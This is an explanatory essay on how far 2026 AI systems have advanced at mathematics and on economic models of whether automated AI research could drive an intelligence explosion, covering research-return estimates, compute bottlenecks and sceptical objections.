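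Researchers can try to answer such questions by training a model only on old texts. So little writing survives from before Newton that a later cut-off would be more practical. Texts from before 1905, for example, include discussions of the small error in Newtonian predictions of Mercury's orbit, which general relativity later explained. Either result would be hard to interpret, because a model with so little training text might fail because it is weak at everything, or succeed because a single modern footnote in an old book revealed the answer.

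Lerchner also argues on philosophical grounds that computation alone can't discover new basic concepts, because connecting physical reality with symbols takes an experiencing agent. AlphaZero is a partial counterexample, since it learned to judge chess positions with no human examples. But its designers had already given it the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to discover from a camera image that pieces exist.

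Letting AI learn by acting in the world might overcome the barrier, but progress would then depend on the speed of physical experiments, because a new concept is useful only if it predicts what happens. Genewein and colleagues also reply that large groups of AI systems could become superintelligent even if no single system passed the barrier. But adding more systems would help only with problems that existing concepts can solve.

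### The mathematics of 2026

Mathematics is the best available test of how far this kind of learning can take a model, because its answers can be checked the most strictly and it has many problems that no person has solved. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to 量子位. Epoch corrected and shortened the set in between, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for those changes to explain. However, the people who wrote the problems know the answers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can go beyond what people know.

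Problems that nobody has solved are a better test, though claims to have solved them need checking. In October 2025, OpenAI employees said that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had only found existing papers that the keeper of a list of Erdős problems had missed.

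The claims of the following year are much stronger.

| Claim | How far people had checked it by late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better arrangements for the unit-distance problem | Outside mathematicians checked the proof |
| Navier–Stokes solution | The Lean proof differs from the written one |
| 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results | About 42 per cent have Lean proofs; OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 |
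| Disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Three specialists took on the task of checking it |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound | Five physicists accepted the Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | Second-hand reports say researchers verified it |

The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that every method for solving certain logic puzzles becomes exponentially slower as the puzzles grow. Two of the three people checking the disproof helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999, according to Inc. Russia. The claim about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, comes from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who used the company's model Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays reports that researchers have verified the claim.

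OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts on 6 October. There seems to be no public count of how many of them outsiders have verified. The three known withdrawals all came from one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. By OpenAI's count, 300 of the remaining 719 had their main result formalised in Lean (Signal Desk, *‘Pure insanity’*, 2026). But four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) pointed out that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

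Those figures had barely changed by the end of November, when Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported three withdrawals and about 42 per cent with Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. So most of the manuscripts are probably right, but outsiders can't yet tell which.

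AI still fails at most of the open problems it tries, although its success rates are remarkable for problems that had defeated specialists. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 groups of results amount to about 9 per cent of that number. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372, or roughly 6 per cent of the problems posed. In Epoch's fixed-budget run, AI solved two of 68 Erdős problems.

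AI solutions to maths problems have become cheap. The Navier–Stokes attempt took about 88 hours, plus 17 to formalise and check the proof, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. It used a large group of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every October result came from one agent answering one prompt, using an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Most of those problems were presumably easier than Navier–Stokes, so the difference in cost doesn't measure how fast the models improved.

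### New concepts or strong search?

Several of these results build on human ideas. The Yang–Mills proof concerns the equations that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces, and it extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that ten people like Balaban would have solved it by the 1990s. The problem therefore seems to have needed a huge amount of skilled work more than a new concept.

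Astra's earlier results are similar. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London called the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people built.

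But building on earlier work doesn't rule out new concepts. Newton's calculus also built on earlier methods for finding tangents and areas. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) credits the October papers with clever new ideas and has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with those ideas once they understood them. Leech and colleagues classify only 21 per cent of the results as counterexamples, so most of the results took more than finding a single case that breaks a rule. Some mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions are so specific or go against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

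New concepts are hard to find in a proof that nobody can read. The committee that accepted the Yang–Mills result checked that the roughly one million lines of Lean code addressed the right problem, but the members don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, says OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, has made his own work simpler, but he doubts whether anyone understands the proof.

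If people or other AI systems start solving unrelated problems with definitions that first appeared in these manuscripts, the model has done more than search. So far, the evidence better supports the view that it searches very well within existing frameworks and produces some new ideas. That is enough to refute the claim that a model trained on human writing can never discover anything people don't know, but it doesn't show that AI could replace the frameworks themselves, as Newton and Einstein did.

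We also can't tell from these results whether the model learned from its own earlier proofs, so they show how good AI has become at mathematics but not whether its gains are growing or shrinking. The other half of the Yang–Mills problem, proving that the theory predicts no massless particles, would be a harder test. Witten thinks that nothing like Balaban's work exists to build on for this half. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off", though he admits that this guess may turn out to look foolish.

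## How could automated AI research cause an intelligence explosion?

An AI that learns from its own solutions still relies on training methods that people devised. If it could devise better methods itself, each improvement might help it find the next. The statistician I. J. Good described a version of this idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). He predicted that once people had a good enough machine, they could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur.

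### An argument from 1965

I. J. Good gave the best-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine would be better at it than the people who designed it, and could design a machine better than itself. Its successor could do the same, so Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

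That conclusion needs another premise, as the philosopher David Chalmers explained in *The Singularity* (2010), which he calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Otherwise, a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer might build a successor only 5 per cent more intelligent than itself, which might build one 2.5 per cent more intelligent again, and so on. Each machine would be more intelligent than the one before, but none would ever be as much as 22 per cent more intelligent than the original designer.

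The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't always better designers. Chalmers replies that the thesis only has to hold for a while. If superintelligence meant 100 times human intelligence, 49 successive increases of 10 per cent would be enough.

Percentages of intelligence are hard to interpret, though, because intelligence has no agreed unit. Chalmers notes that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates it for any ability that makes a system better at creating systems with more of that ability, and suggests programming as a candidate. Other abilities would then explode only if they increased with that one. Similarly, in the economic models of Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, AI may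 rapidly get better at AI research without getting much better at most economically valuable work.

### Why AI research might come first

Some early versions of the argument relied on faster computers. Chalmers describes one by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, which Eliezer Yudkowsky summarised in 1996. If human-level AIs took two years to double the speed of their processors, the faster AIs would double it again in one year, then in six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years. But each new processor has to be manufactured, and a chip factory takes years to build.

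Software can improve without new factories, so recent work has concentrated on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would come from better algorithms, data and code on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* concludes that progress could plausibly keep getting faster even if hardware stayed constant.

An intelligence explosion would not have to wait for robots. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* points out that AI systems unable to make coffee could still do machine-learning research. Data centres would still need technicians, but people already do that work.

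Companies might automate AI research before most other desk work, even though it takes rarer skills than bookkeeping. The results of AI research are quick to test, and Chan and colleagues add that a company that automated it would gain a large advantage over its rivals. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and have better data on it. To automate an accounting firm, they would have to learn the firm's business and persuade it to change.

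The hardest part to automate may be deciding which ideas deserve an experiment, since a bad choice can waste weeks of computing. Some early evidence suggests AI can help with this. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than experts which research ideas would succeed. Another system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers could solve in hours or days.

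### A model of the feedback loop

Once AI did all the research, every improvement would add to the research workforce, but the remaining improvements would be harder to find. To compare the two effects, Chan and colleagues use a standard model from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Software quality; it triples if the same performance needs a third of the computing power |
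| dA/dt | How much software quality improves per unit of time |
| E | Effective research labour |
| λ | How strongly extra labour speeds up research |
| β | How quickly improvements get harder to find |

If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, *g*:

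g = E^λ / A^β

If β is 1, the growth rate that a given group of researchers can achieve halves each time A doubles, because they have already found the easier improvements. Growth therefore slows if the number of human researchers stays fixed.

Full automation changes this because the researchers are themselves software. If a better algorithm halves the computing power each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many. We can then write E = kA, where *k* is a constant, and the growth rate becomes

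g = k^λ A^(λ−β)

When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is the same as saying that

r = λ/β > 1

Chan and colleagues use *r* for the returns to research effort. The following cases assume that β is 1 and that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

| r | Length of the ninth doubling | Time for all nine doublings | Growth |
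|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 41 months | 13 years | Keeps slowing down |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | Steady |
| 1.4 | 15 days | 17 months | Keeps speeding up |

The assumption that E is proportional to A works best if A measures how cheaply a company can run AI researchers of a given ability. Existing estimates of *r* for AI research mostly measure how cheaply it can train a model, and cheaper training leads to better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues therefore have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they admit is questionable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that this would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

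Even if *r* is below 1, automation could cause a large initial burst of progress, because it might take a company from thousands of researchers to millions. Suppose this multiplied effective research labour by 100, with λ at 0.5 and β at 0.7. The pace of progress would immediately rise tenfold. It would then slow, since *r* is only about 0.71, but it would stay above its original level until software was 100,000 times better. If software had previously doubled in quality every 4.5 months, that improvement would take a little over two years, compared with six at the old pace. The real burst would probably be smaller, because the example assumes that research needs only labour.

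### Why other fields have not exploded

Research has become less productive in many fields. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as agriculture, drug development and computer hardware have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at the same rate. In the model's terms, β is well above zero. A sceptic can reasonably expect the same of AI, where researchers have already made easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data.

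But these fields lack the feedback loop that AI research would have once it was fully automated. A better variety of wheat doesn't create more plant breeders, so the number of breeders grows only as fast as society trains and pays them. Faster chips help engineers design the next generation, but the engineers still have to do much of the work. Falling research productivity could therefore slow progress in agriculture without stopping progress in automated AI research from accelerating.

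An automated research workforce could grow much faster than a human one. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold. If software quality doubled every 4.5 months, and the number of automated researchers doubled with it, the automated workforce would grow 100-fold in two and a half years.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good was wrong to write "unquestionably", because even full automation may not lead to an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough. They define "intelligence explosion" more strictly than most, as AI abilities becoming infinite in a finite time. They call progress that keeps speeding up without more people or chips "self-sustaining acceleration", and estimate that today's feedback is still too weak to produce it.

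### Ten times faster in 17 months

To see how quickly progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. These are averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a study from Epoch AI. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes only about 76 per cent as long. For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double

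log₂(10) / 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times

Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements double the efficiency of training. Adding up the nine doublings gives

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Over those 17 months as a whole, software would improve about as much as it would have done in 3.4 years at the old pace. That is fast, but the most extreme part comes afterwards. Infinitely many doublings would take

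4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

so in the model software becomes infinitely good less than two months later. This can't happen. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and that chips can run only so fast, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Nobody knows when. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times as efficient before reaching its limits.

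The 17-month total also depends heavily on the length of the first doubling. Tadepalli combines several estimates of efficiency growth into one that implies a doubling every nine months. Starting from nine months would double the total to about 34 months.

The value of λ is another reason for caution. If λ is 1.40, ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that exponents above 1 are unrealistic. They hope that their data can still give a reasonable estimate of the ratio *r*, even though it can't determine λ and β separately. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If *r* stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with λ at 1 and about 44 months with λ at 0.5.

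Small differences in *r* matter even more. With β fixed at 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the model gives these results:

| r | Improvement in software before progress is ten times as fast | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | About 200 trillion times | 7 years |
| 1.2 | 100,000 times | 2.6 years |
| 1.4 | About 320 times | 17 months |
| 1.9 | About 13 times | 9 months |

If *r* were only 1.07, progress would accelerate so gradually that software might reach its limits before the pace rose tenfold. An *r* above 1 is therefore not enough to compress years of progress into months.

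### Measuring the returns to research

When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, *r* is the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of effort. If effort doubles and quality quadruples, *r* is 2. Estimating *r* requires a measure of both research effort and software quality.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language processing. They compared the counts with existing estimates of how quickly software had improved in each field. Their central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. The 90 per cent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which is consistent with both a rapid explosion and progress that soon fades.

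Tadepalli compares his estimate with other published ones, including Davidson and Houlden's for computer vision and Erdil and colleagues' for computer chess.

| Field | Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
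| Recent AI models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chess has the lowest central estimate and some of the best data on progress, because chess programs' ratings record their improvement over time. For the other fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement and had to assume that progress was steady. But chess programs are a narrow kind of software, so their history may be a poor guide to general AI.

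Tadepalli's calculation is simple. He estimates that AI systems have become about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while the staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of the exact rates gives

0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

His result is uncertain mainly because published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten. When he drew the inputs at random from ranges that cover the published evidence, 49 per cent of the draws led to an explosion. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the ranges himself. In his model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, but he estimates that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

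Counting papers misses some of the effort behind language models. The transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only the staff of AI companies misses the academics whose ideas those companies use. Ho and Whitfill think the true *r* may be higher as a result, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have. If total effort grew more slowly than the measurements suggest, each doubling of effort produced more progress than they imply. Chan and colleagues add that most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, which could also make their values of *r* too low.

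### Did more chips inflate the estimates?

The most serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover. If researchers made more progress because they had more chips, an estimate that credits all of that progress to their labour will be too high. The transformer, for example, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but relatively small ones when they train with little, so it would have looked much less important if the stock of chips had stayed fixed. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

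Ho and Whitfill make a rough correction for this. They estimate that about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on computing and a third on people, and they use these shares to measure how much each input contributes:

F = K^(2/3) L^(1/3)

Here *F* is total research input, *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is labour. If both *K* and *L* double, so does *F*. If only labour doubles, *F* is multiplied by 2^(1/3), a rise of about 26 per cent. In a software-driven explosion the number of AI researchers would grow while the stock of chips stayed roughly fixed, so *r* must be divided by three. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and Ho and Whitfill's other estimates all fall below 1.

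This correction may be too large. It assumes that research will always need as much computing power as today's spending shares imply, but AI researchers might learn more from small experiments or find improvements by reasoning alone. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a more capable researcher may be worth more than their model assumes, which would raise *r*. Still, a plausible change in the assumed role of computing power is enough to turn a predicted explosion into a slowdown.

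The 17-month calculation includes no such correction. For simplicity, Chan and colleagues' model omits limits on computing power and data, so the result applies only if AI researchers never run short of either.

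## What could slow or stop an intelligence explosion?

Automated AI researchers would need chips and time to run experiments, and people might still have to do some of the work. A shortage of chips, time or people could slow progress, however many automated researchers a company had. A decision to hold those researchers back could also slow it.

### Computing power for experiments

AI companies already use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 per cent of its research computing power for final training runs and the other 90 per cent for experiments. If the number of researchers rose a hundredfold while the supply of chips stayed the same, each researcher would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments.

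How much this would slow them depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, tried to estimate this from how four AI companies responded between 2014 and 2024 when the price of computing changed relative to researchers' pay. If the companies readily switched to whichever became cheaper, computing and researchers are good substitutes. If they hardly changed the proportions, the two are complements, and extra researchers would achieve little without extra chips.

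Whitfill and Wu measured experiments in two ways and got opposite answers. One measure is total research computing power. The other is the number of experiments that power could run at close to the size of the largest current models, because researchers may learn little from smaller tests about what works at that size.

This choice can reverse the result. Suppose, as an invented example, that computing becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers' pay, companies use 100 times as much of it per researcher, and the largest models also need 100 times as much computing to train.

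| | Measured as computing power | Measured as near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Price relative to pay | A tenth of what it was | Ten times what it was |
| Amount per researcher | 100 times as much | Unchanged |
| Elasticity of substitution | log 100 / log 10 = 2 | 0 |

On the first measure, computing became cheap and companies bought far more of it. On the second, experiments became ten times as expensive and companies ran just as many, as if they couldn't do without them. Whitfill and Wu's actual estimates differ in the same way: computing and labour are highly substitutable in one specification and strong complements in the other.

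Chan and colleagues conclude from this limited evidence that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms alone would not solve the problem, because they make research and final training more efficient by the same proportion. But nobody knows whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, and AI might find better ways to do so.

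Some algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here *C* is AI capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles *C* from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more chips.

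Real algorithms are probably less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining has become 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale and only 1.5 times as efficient at small scale. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

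Companies could settle much of this by giving research teams random amounts of labour and computing power and comparing their progress. That would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

### Waiting for results

Large training runs can currently take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their 17-month scenario, progress that takes a year today eventually takes about five weeks, which is less time than one such run. Companies might avoid some of this delay by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, or by using more efficient methods to reach the same level sooner. It is unclear how much either approach would help.

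Adding researchers can't always shorten a project. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of proposing, making and testing changes. The usual growth models have no such limit, and in them doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion whether there are a thousand of them or a billion.

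Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, therefore adds a limit on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at once. Better tools raise the limit. For example, an accurate simulator lets engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates AI agents lets more of them work on one project. What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the limit rises.

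| Growth of the limit | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | The usual model's prediction holds |
| Slower than research effort, but faster than the technology itself | Progress still explodes, but later |
| Only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | Growth may become faster but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell expects automation to raise the limit sharply at first, because copies of an AI can share code and results without years of education. Nobody has measured how quickly it would rise after that. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to see at what group size extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Even a low limit wouldn't rule out an explosion, because the agents could also become more intelligent or develop better judgement about which ideas to try.

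### How long does one round take?

In the growth model, software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months because each improvement speeds up research immediately. Real improvements come in rounds, since a company has to build a better system before that system can help with the next one. The philosopher Toby Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that improving in rounds changes the mathematics a great deal.

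Suppose that AI's ability *A* starts at 1 and improves at a rate of *A*² a year. If the feedback is continuous, *A* becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the same improvement comes in yearly rounds, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ²

and *A* goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. That is extraordinarily fast, but *A* is still finite, and it always will be.

Ord proves that progress made in rounds can become infinite in a finite time only if the gains add up to infinity and the lengths of the rounds have a finite sum. If the first round takes three months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into six months. But if the rounds take 3, 3/2, 3/3, 3/4 months and so on, their total length grows without limit, even though each round is shorter than the last.

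Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero. An AI can already rewrite the software around itself in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, so the gains would soon run out. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

This is a strong argument against infinite progress, which hardly anyone in the field expects, but a much weaker one against compressing years of progress into months. If every round of improvement took a company three months but the gains grew from twofold to fourfold, eightfold and 16-fold, its AI would be 1,024 times better by the end of the year.

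If each round multiplied ability by the same amount, Ord would expect growth to speed up as AI took over research and rounds got shorter. Once rounds could get no shorter, growth would continue at a steady, much faster rate and eventually level off. It could level off well below the highest possible intelligence, perhaps because neural networks or the available training data had reached their limits.

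Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines the length of a round with the strength of the feedback. He uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

R = sg / h

Here *g* is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, *s* is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training to reach the next system, and *h* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If *g* is 3, *h* is 2 and the whole gain survives, R is 1.5 and each improvement leads to a larger one. If slow human review or failed tests wipe out half the gain, R falls to 0.75 and the effect dies out.

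Even when R is above 1, extra research effort can't make improvements multiply more than R-fold per round. If R is 1.5 and each round takes six months, an improvement's effect could grow by at most 50% every six months. R can also fall back below 1 as researchers use up the ideas that a particular approach allows.

Burtsev's model also implies that companies that learn from each other could sustain an explosion together even if neither could alone. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Together they have an R of 1.1. Estimates for a single company may therefore miss an acceleration across the industry.

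### Tasks that AI cannot do

If AI could do nine tenths of research tasks instantly and people had to do the rest, research might still go only ten times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) identifies three things that determine AI's effect in any field: the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold up the work. Small differences in the third can have enormous effects.

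Tadepalli calculates the most research that a fixed human staff could support if AI labour were unlimited but could do only a share α of the tasks. Relative to what the staff could do alone, the ceiling is

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ is how easily one kind of research task can replace another.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if tasks can't replace each other (σ near 0) | Ceiling at Tadepalli's value (σ = 0.61) |
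|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times |

The ceiling rises as AI learns more of the remaining tasks, so an explosion doesn't require AI to do all of them, but the human share does have to shrink quickly. For it to shrink fast enough, a measure Tadepalli calls the return to capability has to exceed 1. He estimates it at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, which suggests automation is probably moving fast enough. But he bases the estimate on METR's time horizons, which rest on the assumption that the tasks that take people longest are also the hardest for AI. Deciding whether a result is interesting, for example, may take a person five minutes and still be one of the last tasks AI learns.

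Some evidence suggests that judgement is harder for AI than engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A test of GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to show how often AI research fails, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But such failures matter because a test of coding ability would miss them.

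Agents also seem to run out of good ideas sooner than people do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' improvements cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but they had almost stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run, and better models or instructions might achieve much more.

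If AI can improve only some parts of the training process, progress may come in spurts. Suppose two necessary steps each account for half the cost of training. If AI cut the cost of one to zero, training would cost half as much, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the other. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient on that chip.

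Chan and colleagues cite a more optimistic model by Davidson and colleagues, in which AI research can still explode despite tasks that are hard to automate, if automation proceeds quickly enough in both software and hardware research. Because the model relies on hardware research too, it is weaker support for an explosion from software alone. Nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate.

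### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad combined several of these limits into a general case for scepticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He rejects the hypothesis that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed any human. He considers this an extraordinary claim, because few things grow at an accelerating rate for long, and argues that Chalmers and Bostrom gave too little evidence for it. He expects ideas to get harder to find, the slowest part of the process to hold back the rest, and physical limits to restrict the growth of computing power.

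Defenders of the hypothesis can accept that ideas get harder to find and still argue, as Forethought does, that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Physical limits may lie far above human ability, and Ord points out that a model of accelerating growth can be useful even if it holds only for a while. Thorstad's point about the slowest part is harder to answer, because the answer depends on how quickly AI learns the remaining tasks.

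Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in chess programs' Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten every eight years. Ord therefore thinks progress in chess could equally well count as linear or exponential.

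This weakens the chess example considerably, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion will happen. That depends on how much a more capable AI speeds up research, whatever scale we use to measure capability. In 2024, Thorstad could reasonably complain that hardly anyone had tried to measure this speedup.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues have since tried to measure it. They start from two feedback loops that work without any growth in chips or human researchers. Better algorithms change how hard it is to find the next improvement, usually by making it harder. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find improvements faster. Progress keeps accelerating if

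s + ab > 1

where *s* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency directly speeds up the discovery of new improvements, *a* is the percentage by which it raises AI capability, and *b* is the percentage by which a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery. Suppose *s* is 0.3, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5. The total is 0.8, so growth gradually slows. If AI became twice as useful to researchers, *b* would be 1 and the total 1.3, and growth would keep speeding up.

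Revenue creates feedback loops that are slower than the software loops. More capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data to make the next AI more capable. These loops could accelerate AI progress even if the software loops were too weak to do so alone. But they depend on chip factories and investors, and the economy might eventually be unable to finance further growth.

To apply their condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it as a product of three numbers that must exceed 1.

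| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year |
| Gain in capability from better algorithms | 6.5 | Capability points gained when efficiency rises 2.7-fold |
| Gain in research effort from each capability point | Unknown | Very little direct evidence |

The capability points come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Each extra point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Tripling efficiency would add about seven points, which at that rate would be just enough to triple research effort and produce the next tripling of efficiency.

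Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent. Early studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Spreading this over 16 points gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9 per cent a point. At 15 per cent a point, their productivity would have had to rise more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Research needs chips as well as labour, so even a real fourfold gain in engineering would mean a smaller gain in research as a whole.

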